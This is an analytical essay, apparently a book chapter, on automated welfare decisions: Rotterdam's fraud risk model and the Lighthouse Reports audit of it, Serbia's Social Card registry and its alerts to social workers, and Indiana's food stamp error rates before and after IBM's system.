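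The known outcomes fit this account. If the city's estimate is roughly right, consultants cleared about two-thirds of the people the model had picked. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. According to a monitoring report by Gemeente Rotterdam, 3.2 percent of the 4,478 re-examinations in 2021, across all selection methods, ended in termination. People who kept their benefits had not necessarily been cleared, since the city could also demand money back or impose a fine. Still, officials would have found far more violations if they had simply trusted the score.

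The article's few interviews suggest the same thing. Pepita Ceelie, who is 61 and chronically ill, told the journalists that the city had investigated her in 2015, before the model existed, and again in 2021, when the model selected her. Investigators found no wrongdoing either time. Jacqueline Nieuwstraten, a lawyer who has handled dozens of appeals against the city's penalties, complained that investigators did not properly consider people's circumstances. Her complaint is about strictness, and Oran's case shows that officials could be too strict without a model. Arkansas nurses cited the computer, but no recipient in the article describes a Rotterdam investigator citing a score. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said that human consultants always made the final decision, but the article quotes none of these consultants.

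Rotterdam's officials thus departed from the score in most cases without knowing it. But they could clear a person only by investigating her. Ceelie had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and the city took more than five months to close her case. The model had ranked a mother whom the journalists call Imane as high risk. She went to her interview in October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery, with her rental contract, copies of her passports and months of bank statements. The investigators told her these were the wrong statements and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefit until she sent the right statements two days later. She said it took her two years to recover.

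The city's documents differ on how serious a re-examination was. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam insisted that a re-examination was a periodic conversation, not a fraud investigation, and that most irregularities were errors that people needed to correct. In its privacy assessment eight months earlier, the city had acknowledged that a re-examination has a considerable impact on a person. The assessment is closer to what recipients described. Lighthouse Reports also describes home visits in which officials counted toothbrushes, but it is unclear how often a high score led to such a visit.

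Someone could in principle have reviewed the list before the city sent the invitations. According to the register, the city invited the highest scorers unless an exception applied, such as a recent investigation. Staff could check for a recent investigation by looking up a date, without considering whether the score made sense. Judging the score would have been very hard, because the model had up to 4,500 decision points across its 500 trees. The people on the list were no better able to question it. A leaflet by Gemeente Rotterdam (2024) tells recipients that they can complain about how an official treats them and object to the final decision, but it offers no way to object to being selected.

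Keeping the selection method from consultants was a sensible protection, but it meant that a consultant who cleared one young mother after another could not have known, or reported, that the model kept selecting them. Only someone who compared the results by selection method and by group could have noticed. The city retrained the model every year on the latest findings, so each person a consultant cleared became an example of compliance for the next version. This was the only way officials' judgement could correct the model, but it was slow and did nothing for people who had already been interviewed.

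### The Lighthouse Reports experiment

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model partly through freedom-of-information requests and the training data by accident. The city had refused to release the data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts contained the actual records, without names. The journalists could then run these records through the model.

The investigators tested each input in two ways. First they compared groups as they appeared in the data, such as parents and people without children. Then they made copies of the whole dataset and changed only one characteristic, so that everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. In both tests they counted how many people scored in the top 10 percent, the threshold in the city's own code.

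The two tests can give different results. Parents were a little more than twice as likely as other people to have a high score. But when the journalists changed only parenthood, people with one child exceeded their expected share of the high-risk group by 9 percent, so most of the gap came from other things in parents' records, such as their relationships. The second test gave clearer evidence of an effect for gender, with women 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to have a high score. Language had a larger effect, since people were 2.22 times as likely to have a high score when the journalists set all the relevant inputs to poor Dutch for everyone as when they set them to good Dutch.

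Younger people also scored higher. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Age was the model's most important input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

Small differences could add up to an investigation. The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man, who stood at place 16,815 on a list of 30,000 on which the highest places belonged to the riskiest people. They changed his record step by step:

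- Making him a woman moved him up 4,542 places.
- Two children added another 2,134.
- Being single after a long relationship added 3,267.
- Trouble paying bills added 1,959, which put the imaginary recipient at place 28,717, within the top tenth.

These ranks are approximate. The city had supplied only the average and spread of its scores, so the journalists generated 30,000 artificial scores for comparison. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps, because the trees combine characteristics. A man and a woman may face different questions, and the same change can raise one person's score and lower another's.

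The experiment's main weakness is that it could not show whether the higher scores were mistaken. If young parents break the rules more often, an accurate model will give them higher scores. To find out, the journalists needed to know which people in the data had a recorded violation, and the city refused to tell them. Even that information would not have answered the question, since a group that officials have investigated more intensively will have more recorded violations. The training data also differed from the general population of recipients, and some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. They tested only the last version of the model, though 70 percent of its inputs were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

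The experiment shows that two people could differ only in sex or language and receive different scores. Rotterdam accepted this and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city could have known this earlier, because the model's code included a script for checking whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

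De Rotte said that the city had run similar tests instead and found that some groups were over-represented. That makes the unused script less damning, but the city's conduct is harder to defend. It changed the inputs four times and kept using the model until 2021. That year Moti still maintained there was "no bias in both the input and output".

### The Court of Audit and the failed successor

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which examines the city's policies for the council, made the matter public in April 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), found that nobody had clear overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that their developers and users did not coordinate enough. The welfare model was its main example. The auditors could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the model, and a recipient could not find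 out what part it had played in her invitation. They also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for migrant background and bias the results, and found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city later claimed that the model outperformed random checks, which partly answers the last criticism but doesn't address the others.

Within days FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, asked the council to stop profiling recipients until it was clear whether this could be lawful. They also wanted the city to help people with their paperwork, which might have prevented many of the honest mistakes the model was learning to predict. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. That July Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) drew up rules for governing algorithms and named the audit as an important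 reason. The city developed no new version of the model after 2020 and finished the last re-examinations based on it in 2021.

The council still wanted a model, and at the end of 2021 the city began to prepare a successor. It planned to correct several of the old one's faults:

- Data scientists would train it only on people the city had chosen at random.
- They would leave out any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic, such as origin or sex, and look more closely at those just below.
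- The people the model selected would have to mirror all recipients, so that if 40 percent of recipients were women, 40 percent of those selected would be too.
- The model would have to be at least 1 percent more effective than random selection.

This was a serious attempt, and training on random checks would have removed the distortion from tips and themed investigations. But it does not follow, as the privacy assessment claims, that a model trained this way is by definition more effective than random selection. Random checks give the model representative data on who breaks the rules, but it will do no better than random selection if the remaining inputs have little to do with violations. The demand for a mirror image made success harder still, because violations often concern partners and housemates, and a model that uses this will tend to select some kinds of household more than others.

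The city had paused development by June 2023. Soon after, the Dutch data protection authority asked the city about the algorithm, and the city told the council that it saw the request as an opportunity to be completely transparent. The register now lists the outcome as final. The city could not rule out that the model would use information connected with nationality or origin, and found it impossible to build one that fitted its policy. Amsterdam later ran a pilot with a similar aim. The Court of Audit's second report on Rotterdam's algorithms was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities.

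### The fraud scorecard

Other Dutch municipalities had been scoring recipients for much longer with a far simpler tool, the *fraudescorekaart*, or fraud scorecard. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes it as a spreadsheet with a short program that more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades. The national employment agency made it available. It assigned points for factors such as education level, working as a taxi driver and living in a poor neighbourhood. No outside party had ever validated the calculations, and many of the indicators were based on opinion. Rotterdam's model was at least trained on real cases, and the city measured its performance.

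A person could have worked out a scorecard result by hand, so in that respect it was easier to review than 500 decision trees. But while Rotterdam's score affected only whether an official examined someone, scores elsewhere could affect how officials treated people, with frequent checks and unannounced home visits for those at high risk. In Horst aan de Maas, a municipality in the southeast, a woman called Tamara had many such visits. Lighthouse Reports could not confirm her score, but her treatment closely matched the municipality's protocol for high scores. Officials who visit someone more often because she is supposed to be high risk have more chances to find something wrong, and knowing about the supposed risk may make them quicker to see it.

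The scorecard disappeared nationally in 2020. Internal emails show officials were worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits affair. A group of municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same calculations in another program, DPS-Matrix. After journalists asked about it, four of them said they would stop.

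## Serbian social workers and Social Card alerts

A Serbian social worker receives both the alert and the record that triggered it, whereas an income consultant in Rotterdam did not know whether the risk model had selected the person she was interviewing. The record can be enough to decide the case. If the tax office correctly lists 100,000 dinars (about €850) under the name of a man on social assistance, he is over the income limit and the social worker has no judgment to make. Her review protects him only if she can check whether the record is correct and act on what she finds.

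### From state records to an alert

Serbian governments had wanted a central welfare registry since 2017, when the labour minister praised Denmark's version as the "perfect system". Parliament adopted the Social Card Law in February 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The World Bank funded the registry as part of a public-sector loan of €82.6 million. According to Amnesty International, nearly all of Serbia's centres for social work, the local offices that decide claims, were using the registry by September 2023.

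The labour ministry wanted to distribute benefits more fairly, process claims more efficiently and reduce fraud. Applicants used to go from office to office collecting paper proof of their poverty. Amnesty International accepts that the registry spared some of them this, although some centres still ask for the papers. In January 2023 the newspaper Novosti reported that social assistance was still going to 1,134 dead people. Comparing databases can catch such errors much more reliably than checking paper files.

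The registry collects records on the applicant and on "related persons", whose income or property may affect the claim. The law allows these to include a former partner from an unmarried relationship, but does not make clear when that person's money should count. About 1,400 officials can view the results.

The software then compares the records with the eligibility rules, which come from a different act, the Law on Social Protection, and were not changed by the registry. Besides the income limit, the rules in 2023 allowed a household no more than one room per person and half a hectare of land. Its movable property could be worth at most six times the basic monthly benefit, or roughly €580, so a family could lose its assistance for owning even a fairly poor used car.

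When a record conflicts with a rule, the registry sends an alert to a social worker at the local centre. Red alerts are the most urgent, yellow ones are less urgent, and green ones are not urgent. A red alert can also mean that someone may qualify for a further benefit, so the colour does not show whether the alert is bad news for the claimant. The social worker then opens an inquiry, which the ministry describes as finding out whether the discrepancy can be easily resolved, and decides the outcome.

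The registry repeats its checks periodically, but only for people in the system. Once a person loses assistance, the registry keeps their data for ten years in a "passive state" and stops processing it. If a man on assistance earns too much in May, the registry will alert his social worker. If he loses assistance as a result and earns nothing in June, the social worker will get no alert, and the man has to wait three months and apply again.

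The ministry's reason is that processing a former recipient's data without a request would breach data protection. That is a fair point about people who have left the system, but it does not explain what happened to Katarina, a woman in the town of Kraljevo whose family collects and sells scrap. Her papers show that the local centre based her assistance for November 2022 to July 2023 on what her household earned in November alone, although its income varied a lot from month to month.

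### Who has to correct a wrong record

Under the Social Card Law, the registry is the authoritative source of data for the social worker's decision. The ministry told Amnesty International that a claimant who disputes a record is responsible for having it corrected in the database it came from.

There are reasons for both rules. A social worker should not be able to edit a tax record, and if every centre chose which records to believe, a claimant's entitlement would depend on the centre. Critics were already making that complaint before the registry, when they objected to arbitrary income estimates and political pressure in the centres. Together, however, the rules mean that a doubtful record counts as true until the claimant disproves it. All the claimants in the table, whose names Amnesty International changed, lost their assistance at least partly because of such a record.

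| Claimant | Record in the registry | Claimant's account |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdan | 90,000 dinars in a bank account | He has no bank account |
| Brane | 100,000 dinars in a bank account | He has no active account; the tax office's own papers later proved its mistake |
| Jelena | Earnings of 150,000 dinars over three months | She worked four days and earned 6,000 dinars |
| Dinko | Two cars in his father's name | The family sold them for scrap years earlier |

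Bogdan had to prove that the money did not exist. When he asked the centre which bank it was in, the staff could not tell him and said that getting the paperwork was his job. In Dinko's case, the cars had existed, but his father had never deregistered them. According to a legal-aid worker, scrap dealers often buy cars for cash and avoid tax by not putting them in their own names. A seller who wants to correct the record years later may have no receipt and not know where to find the buyer.

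Jelena's case is the most troubling because she had proof of her income. The Central Register of Compulsory Social Insurance, a state body that records earnings, confirmed that she had earned 6,000 dinars. She gave this confirmation to the centre, which ended her assistance anyway. By her account, the staff told her they "can't do anything, it's the computer that says it". Two state bodies had different figures for her income, and the centre seems to have used the one in the registry.

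Claimants also have only 15 days to appeal, and Brane needed a few weeks to get the document that showed the tax office's mistake. Anyone who misses the deadline has to wait three months before applying again. Serbian law gives the claimant most of the work, while Indiana's food stamp rules at least required the agency to do its own part first.

A registry's data could be the starting point for a decision without being binding. A social worker who did not accept a tax record could write down why, attach the evidence and decide accordingly, without changing the record. That would have been enough in Jelena's case.

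Even this would not have solved Brane's other problem, a used car he had bought to take his epileptic son to hospital. He had not repaid the loan for it, so he could no longer register, use or sell it, and it stood in front of his house. The centre told him that his family could not have its assistance back until he sold it. The record correctly showed that he owned the car. He needed an official with the discretion to decide that a car nobody could drive or sell was not an asset.

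### The funeral donation

The woman who lost her assistance in February 2023 and won her second appeal that November appears in Amnesty International's report as Mirjana. She lived in social housing in Belgrade. When her daughter died unexpectedly that February, she could not pay for the funeral, and a human rights organisation donated 20,000 dinars (about €170) by transfer to her bank account.

The payment probably reached the tax office's records, and then the registry, through the tax filing that accompanied it. The registry classed it as income. The limit for a person living alone was less than 12,000 dinars a month, so the recorded payment put Mirjana well over it. The Belgrade centre told her she no longer qualified.

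Her tax record also contained other money that she had never handled. A company that had displaced her and her neighbours for a development project was paying for their new housing. It paid the building's management firm directly, but the transfers named the residents as beneficiaries, so these payments also looked like income.

It would have been odd to tell Mirjana to correct these records at their source, because the payments had taken place and somebody may have reported them properly for tax purposes. Whether a donation for a funeral should count against social assistance is a question of welfare law, which a social worker is better placed to answer than a tax clerk. The social worker could probably have found out what the money was for in one conversation with Mirjana.

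It is not known whether she had that conversation. The ministry disputed most of the facts, attributed the termination to "a social worker error" and insisted that the data could not have been wrong. Amnesty International had the complete file and stands by its account. If the ministry is right, the social worker was free to disregard the donation but did not, either because she rubber-stamped the alert or because she misread the rules. If she believed, like some of her colleagues elsewhere, that she could not go against an alert, her review was nominal. The successful appeal fits either explanation, because it shows only that someone higher up could reverse the decision. The first appeal failed, so at least two official decisions were wrong.

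Ben Green's warning about human oversight applies closely to the ministry's reply. By the ministry's reasoning, the registry is never at fault, because the social worker should have noticed any error. This would be fair if the ministry had also told social workers plainly that they may reject the registry's alerts.

### The reasons social workers gave

Amnesty International did its research between November 2022 and September 2023. It interviewed 21 recipients in person, 15 of them Roma, and read the case files of five people who had appealed. It also spoke to four social workers, eight government officials and eight representatives of civil society organisations. According to the report, all 21 recipients lost support after the law took effect. At least three of the people it quotes were receiving assistance when the researchers met them, so some had presumably got it back.

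These interviews are good evidence of how a termination can happen, but not of how often it does. If social workers looked into ten alerts and dismissed nine, the researchers would have met only the one claimant whose benefits were terminated. Several interviewees also had help from aid organisations, so their cases may be better documented than most.

The evidence from staff is thinner, drawing on four social workers in a country where 1,400 officials use the registry. The report cites an interview with one social worker for its finding that social workers deferred to data they knew to be wrong. The account of staff who felt watched comes from one centre. These accounts may still be true, and frightened employees are hard to recruit for interviews, but they can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

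Most of the recipients said social workers had blamed the "new system". One common answer was, "There is nothing I can do, it's the new system from Belgrade that decided." When Arkansas nurses gave a similar answer, it was plainly true. In Serbia, it might be true, the social worker might be mistaken, or she might find it easier to blame Belgrade than to defend a decision she agreed with.

Some social workers told the researchers that overriding an alert was technically impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description, in which an alert only starts an inquiry. If that description is right, a social worker who finds an alert mistaken has nothing to override and just records that the claimant still qualifies. A demonstration of the software would show which account is correct. The authorities declined to publish the registry's full documentation, so Amnesty International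 worked out how the registry operates from tender documents, training materials, letters and interviews.

Being unable to correct the data is a separate and, on its own, lesser complaint. A social worker who cannot change a false bank balance may still be able to decide that it is false. But the balance stays in the registry, so the next periodic check will presumably produce the same alert, and she will have to justify her decision again. She will also be contradicting a source that is authoritative under the law. After a few such cases, it probably seems sensible to send the claimant to the tax office instead.

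Some social workers said the software prevented them from overriding an alert, while others said they feared sanctions if they did. Nobody needs to fear punishment for something the software prevents, so either the two groups meant different things by overriding an alert, or some of them were wrong about what the software allowed. The report gives no example of the ministry punishing a social worker for an override, but the fear could still affect decisions.

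Poor training may explain part of the disagreement. Amnesty International found that social workers often did not know how to explain a discrepancy to the claimant, correct a mistake or deal with an alert. A social worker who was never shown how to resolve an alert in the claimant's favour may well conclude that she can't. Amnesty puts more emphasis on the lack of training about automation bias, but that training seems less urgent for social workers who already know that a record is wrong.

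The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If the software has no way to reject a mistaken alert, Serbian review of disputed records is as nominal as any in Arkansas, and only a change to the software or the law would help. If the option exists but staff do not know about it, a day's training and a clear circular might restore most of their power. Fear is harder to remove, because any assurance of autonomy would come from the ministry that staff believe is watching them.

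### Accurate records in Kraljevo

Many people who lost assistance had no false record to dispute. In an informal settlement in Kraljevo, more than a hundred families lost assistance in the first months after the registry detected their earnings from selling scrap and bottles. This figure comes from staff at the local centre, not from the claimants. The centre has since restored assistance to some of the families.

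Edna, who lives with six small children, said a social worker phoned to tell her that her family's monthly payment of 20,000 dinars would stop. Her husband had made about 45,000 dinars selling scrap over several months and now counted as gainfully employed. Nobody disputes that he sold the scrap. Before the Social Card registry, a social worker could have chosen to overlook the income, but that is no longer possible.

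One of the Kraljevo cases is puzzling even if the rules are as strict as they seem. Milan said he lost 8,000 dinars a month after earning 1,000 or 2,000 dinars from old tins. Those earnings were far below the income limit, so they should have reduced his assistance rather than ended it. He may have had other income that he did not mention. The centre may also have treated him as employed, like Edna's husband, since the rules also consider whether the able-bodied members of a household are unemployed. In that case the social worker still had to judge whether selling a bag of tins amounts to employment.

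The law's requirements are also disputed. Trifković, Marinković and colleagues argue in *A System Adverse to the Poor*, a report on social rights in Serbia in 2024, that officials unlawfully count income from seasonal work when assessing claims, even though the government has amended the regulations. If they are right, some accurate records led to wrong decisions, and a social worker would have needed to know that her instructions conflicted with the law to prevent them.

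### The ministry's reply and the state audit

The ministry rejected Amnesty International's findings. It insisted that social workers decide claims autonomously and denied that the registry involves any automation. That denial is hard to take seriously, since software collects the records, compares them and sends out the alerts, but what counts as an automated decision in law is a harder question.

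It also maintained that its data on income were "100% accurate" and that it had found no mistakes in the source data since the registry began, though it accepted that the original databases could contain errors. The tax office's mistake about Brane shows that at least one did. The claim of perfect accuracy also undermines the claim of autonomy, because a social worker who reports a false record to her superiors has to contradict the official position.

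The ministry's best argument is that social workers have more time to talk to people if the registry collects the papers. The social workers who spoke to Amnesty International disagreed, and Amnesty concluded that home visits had become less of a priority. Trifković and colleagues offer some reasons why social workers may not have gained that time. Some told them that SOZIS, another new information system, had made their work harder. It cost 800 million dinars. Some centres were also short of printer paper and cartridges. The Social Card system cost more than 656 million dinars between 2022 and August 2024, enough to pay the full 2023 benefit to about 4,800 single people for a year.

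The ministry also pointed to 106,838 cases in the first year in which the registry showed that people could claim something more, such as child benefit or free childcare. This is a real benefit, and it contradicts the claim in a heading of Amnesty International's report that the registry tracks only changes that can lead to a loss. The accurate complaint is that the registry checks for extra entitlements only among people who already receive something, and stops checking once they have been removed.

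The figure counts cases, so one family could account for several, and it does not show how many people went on to receive the extra benefit. The ministry gave no matching figure for alerts that led to a termination, so nobody can tell whether a typical red alert helps or harms the person it concerns, or how often social workers decide that an alert was mistaken.

Serbia's State Audit Institution found that the registry's application controls, the checks built into a program to stop wrong or missing data from passing through it, were incomplete. This gives reason to doubt the ministry's confidence in its data. The institution also found that centres were short of staff and received alerts meant for other offices. Sorting out these alerts takes time that an understaffed centre does not have, and it may teach social workers to process alerts quickly instead of investigating them.

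The auditors also found that nobody regularly monitored the system's logs, which automatically record who did what in the system and when. Social workers feared that the ministry was watching their every step, though it apparently did not look very often. Their fear was still reasonable, because they had no way of knowing how often anyone checked, and a superior could still use the logs to find out who had approved a particular claim.

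The lack of monitoring also harmed claimants. The system was intrusive enough to worry staff, but the ministry did not use it to learn from them. Regular study of the logs might have shown how often social workers rejected alerts, which databases produced the most mistakes, and whether some centres never rejected any alerts.

### What the fall in recipients can show

The most widely quoted evidence against the registry is the falling number of people on social assistance. A 11 Initiative's *Social Card continues to push poor people out of the social protection* (2026) reports a drop of more than 60,000 people in four years. A 11 is a Serbian organisation that gives welfare recipients free legal aid and wants parliament to repeal the law. It obtained the latest figures from the ministry through a freedom-of-information request. The earlier figures come from Amnesty International, and the monthly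 averages are calculated from both.

| Date | Recipients | Average monthly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 268,000 | – |
| 2020 | about 210,000 | about 2,400 |
| March 2022 | about 211,000 | none |
| August 2023 | 176,000 | about 2,100 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 | about 1,200 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 | about 230 |

The number was falling just as fast before the registry existed, so something else must have caused the fall between 2018 and 2020, and that cause may have continued. But the table also gives some support to A 11, because the fall stopped for about two years and resumed at roughly the time the law took effect. The pandemic may have caused the pause by keeping people on assistance in 2020 and 2021. The registry is still a plausible cause of part of the later fall, particularly given what staff in Kraljevo reported, but the totals cannot show how large a part.

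Serbia pays people it considers able to work for only nine months of the year, so the total may vary with the season. This may affect the fall of 35,000 in the first 17 months, which compares March 2022 with August 2023. The four-year fall of about 61,000 is more reliable because it compares one March with another.

Even the safer figure is the number of people who left minus the number who joined, not a count of terminations. A 11 writes that exactly 2,756 people lost their right to assistance in the year to March 2026, or seven a day. But the total would also have fallen by 2,756 if 30,000 people had left and 27,244 had joined. The true number who lost assistance that year is probably much higher, and some of them will have found work, moved away or died.

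Wrongful terminations are even harder to identify from the totals. The centre wrongly cut Mirjana off for months, but if she was back on assistance by March 2026, her case does not affect the four-year fall. A person whose payments the registry correctly stopped after their death adds one to the fall. A poor family that never applied because it had heard about the scrap collectors in Kraljevo also adds to it, even though no social worker made a decision about the family.

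The ministry attributes the decline to better living standards. Amnesty International objects that absolute poverty has stayed at about 7 percent of the population. This is strong evidence that many people still need help, but weaker evidence that officials are deciding cases wrongly, because people can be poor and still not qualify. In 2023 the income limit was about 1,000 dinars a month below the absolute poverty line of 12,500, so a person with 12,000 dinars was poor by the government's own measure but had no right to assistance. The state also raises the limit only in line with consumer prices, so if the lowest incomes grow faster than prices, people can lose their entitlement without escaping poverty.

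To count wrongful terminations, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the cases that social workers closed after an alert, with home visits. Federal reviewers produced a comparable error rate for food stamps in Indiana. Amnesty International has called for a review of flagged cases, mainly to check whether the registry discriminates. That review could also establish how many alerts were mistaken and what social workers did about them.

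### Appeals and the constitutional challenge

Recipients filed only 1,818 appeals against terminations in the registry's first four years. A 11 Initiative treats this as clear evidence that people do not know their rights or cannot use them. That is probably true of many recipients, given the 15-day deadline and the shortage of legal aid. But the number could also be low because most decisions were correct, or because people who had found work saw no reason to object.

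Dividing the number of appeals by the 60,000 fall in recipients gives a rate of 3 percent, but this is a poor measure of how often people appealed. The 60,000 is a net figure, so it leaves out many of the people who lost assistance. On the other hand, one decision can cover a whole family, such as Dinko's household of nine, so there were fewer decisions to appeal than people affected. Some claimants also appealed twice. A 11 does not report how many appeals succeeded, and even a low success rate would not show that the decisions were sound. In Arkansas, few appeals succeeded even though the software had given hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours.

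Appeals could not have made up for weak review in the centres. They averaged about 450 a year across the 167 towns and cities where the registry operates, or fewer than three per town each year. Even if every appeal had exposed a mistake, the ministry would have learned of very few mistakes this way. For most claimants, the social worker who received the alert was the only official likely to reconsider the record.

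A 11 describes terminations as automated and reports that, according to social workers, the system imposes decisions on them. This goes further than Amnesty International's finding that social workers still make the determination but often feel unable to depart from the alert. The difference could matter in Serbia's Constitutional Court, which A 11 asked to review the law in April 2022, a month after it took effect. Amnesty International and seven other human rights organisations submitted a legal opinion in support that November. As of 3 June 2026, the court had not ruled.

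The court can act faster, as it did in June 2024, when it suspended the whole of Serbia's Law on Gender Equality while considering objections to it. Trifković and colleagues call this step highly unusual, and the court had suspended an entire law only twice before. The Social Card Law has stayed in use throughout the court's review.

A ruling against the Social Card Law would not restore assistance to most of the families in Kraljevo, because the income limit and the restrictions on property are in the Law on Social Protection, which A 11 is not challenging in this case. People in Jelena's position would gain the most. The registry would no longer be authoritative by statute, so a social worker could weigh their evidence against the tax office's figure.

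## Whether caseworkers decided better before automation

Letting a social worker weigh a claimant's evidence against an official record helps the claimant only if the social worker weighs it fairly. Governments that automated benefit decisions often argued that caseworkers made mistakes, treated similar people differently and sometimes did favours. If they were right, some claimants would have suffered without any software, and bringing back caseworkers' judgement would also bring back the older errors. Indiana offers the best test of this argument, because the federal government measured the state's errors every year and the new system reached only some of its counties.

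### Indiana's errors before and after 2007

When Governor Daniels signed the IBM contract, his office called the existing system "failing" and promised fewer errors, less fraud and savings of nearly $500 million in administrative costs over ten years (*Governor signs contract to modernize state eligibility system*, 2006). Zach Main toured the agency's 107 offices and concluded that its 2,000 or so caseworkers had "about 2,000 ways of doing business", according to Government Technology's *Integration and Outsourcing Simplify Social Services in Indiana*. He said the agency made mistakes in 12 percent of food stamp cases and 36 percent of Medicaid eligibility decisions, and that the Medicaid errors usually favoured people who did not qualify.

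Some of Main's complaints are convincing. Only the assigned caseworker handled a client's paper file, so a client who came in when that caseworker was ill made the trip for nothing. A caseworker who knew little about a programme put all her clients at a disadvantage. One who controlled a case from beginning to end could also pay people who were not entitled to benefits. Wu and Meyer mention a caseworker who worked with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. Main said that more than 20 employees had been arrested for fraud in the years before he arrived, and that they had stolen about $50,000 each. The total would be roughly $1 million, in an agency with a budget of $7 billion.

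His error figures are harder to judge, because he did not explain how the agency measured errors and he was defending a contract. NCPA, a think tank, also put the error rate at 12 percent for food stamps, and at 26 percent for cash aid to families, but it may have been repeating the state's own numbers.

Federal records can be used to check whether food stamp decisions were better before automation. Every month, each state reviews a sample of households that receive food stamps and another of households it has refused or removed. Federal reviewers then recheck some of these reviews. The first sample gives the payment error rate, which is the share of benefit money that the state overpaid or underpaid. The second gives the negative error rate, which measures improper denials and closures. The rates below, in percent, come from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance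 Program Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2010* (2011). Fiscal year 2008 began in October 2007, the month the first counties converted.

| Fiscal year | Indiana's system | Payment errors, Indiana | Payment errors, US | Improper denials, Indiana | Improper denials, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Assigned caseworkers | 6.64 | 5.99 | 6.37 | 8.02 |
| 2007 | Assigned caseworkers | 6.94 | 5.64 | 5.90 | 10.94 |
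| 2008 | IBM system spreading | 7.51 | 5.01 | 13.62 | 10.96 |
| 2009 | IBM system in 59 counties | 7.13 | 4.36 | 13.69 | 9.41 |
| 2010 | Change to the hybrid system | 2.60 | 3.81 | 4.00 | 8.43 |

Before automation, Indiana's caseworkers made many payment errors, somewhat more than the national average, though fewer in 2007 than caseworkers in Ohio and Michigan. Main's figure of 12 percent is compatible with an official rate of about 7 percent if he was counting cases rather than dollars. In 2010, the only year for which the report gives both figures, the share of Indiana's cases with an error was more than twice the share of dollars in error.

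In 2007, Indiana's caseworkers under the old system improperly turned people away at little more than half the national rate. Under the IBM system, that rate more than doubled, and payments did not become more accurate. The payment error rate stayed above 7 percent even as the national rate fell.

ACS took over most of the caseworkers halfway through fiscal 2007, but improper denials did not rise that year. They rose when counties began to change how the caseworkers worked. This suggests that the new procedures did more damage than the change of employer, although half a year is a short test.

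These rates are a limited measure of judgement. The negative error rate is less rigorous than the payment error rate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Food Stamp Error Rates Hold at Record Low Levels in 2005*, because it tests whether the state followed proper procedures before refusing someone. Some of the people Indiana refused improperly may not have qualified anyway. Payment errors include cases where the client failed to report something. In 2010, 88 percent of the discrepancies behind Indiana's payment errors concerned income or deductions. Food stamp rules leave little discretion, so the rates mostly measure how well officials established facts.

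The rates in the table are lowest for the year of the hybrid system. State officials credited that system with reducing payment errors, according to *Indiana Rewarded for Reducing Food Stamp Errors*, an Associated Press story published by WFPL. Local caseworkers with electronic files could plausibly have done better than either caseworkers with paper files or a call centre. However, in the same year Illinois and Texas cut their payment errors by about as much, and Michigan's improper denials fell from 28 percent to 8 percent. Something other than Indiana's hybrid system must have caused those improvements, and it may have helped Indiana too.

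### Counties with and without the IBM system

State-wide error rates combine converted and unconverted counties. Wu and Meyer separated the two groups, using records linked to tax data for nearly 3 million benefit recipients. They measured how many people were on each programme, not whether each decision was right.

The state converted 12 counties in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. It left the most populous areas for later, so the converted counties were poorer and more rural than the others, and simply comparing enrolment in the two groups would have been misleading. Wu and Meyer instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes:

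*effect = change in converted counties − change in unconverted counties*

Suppose that enrolment rose by 12 percent where nothing had changed and fell by 3 percent where the new system had arrived. The estimated effect is then a fall of 15 percent. Subtracting the second change matters here because the recession was pushing food stamp enrolment up everywhere. Anyone who looked only at the converted counties would have missed most of the loss. The full calculation does this for every county and month at once:

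*log(enrolment) = county's usual level + state-wide level that month + β × converted + population + error*

"Converted" is 1 for a county after it received the system and 0 otherwise. A β of −0.10 means about 10 percent fewer people than expected.

Wu and Meyer assume that the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without IBM's involvement. Nobody can prove that, but food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, through recessions and booms. They left out the two largest counties, in the Indianapolis and Chicago areas, because no converted county resembled them. The results changed little when they dropped the 26 counties worst hit by floods or added counties just across the state border. They also compared Indiana as a whole with a weighted average of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, and found that the gap in food stamp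 enrolment reached about 10 percent.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect after one year | Average over three years | Six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for families | 6 months | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| Food stamps | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −10% | −3%, too uncertain to rule out zero |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

About 251,000 people in the converted counties were on food stamps just before the change, so a 15 percent fall is roughly 38,000 people. That is far below the million denials and losses of benefits that Eubanks reports, but her figure can count the same person more than once. Someone who was refused twice and then accepted adds two denials to it without contributing to the lasting fall in enrolment.

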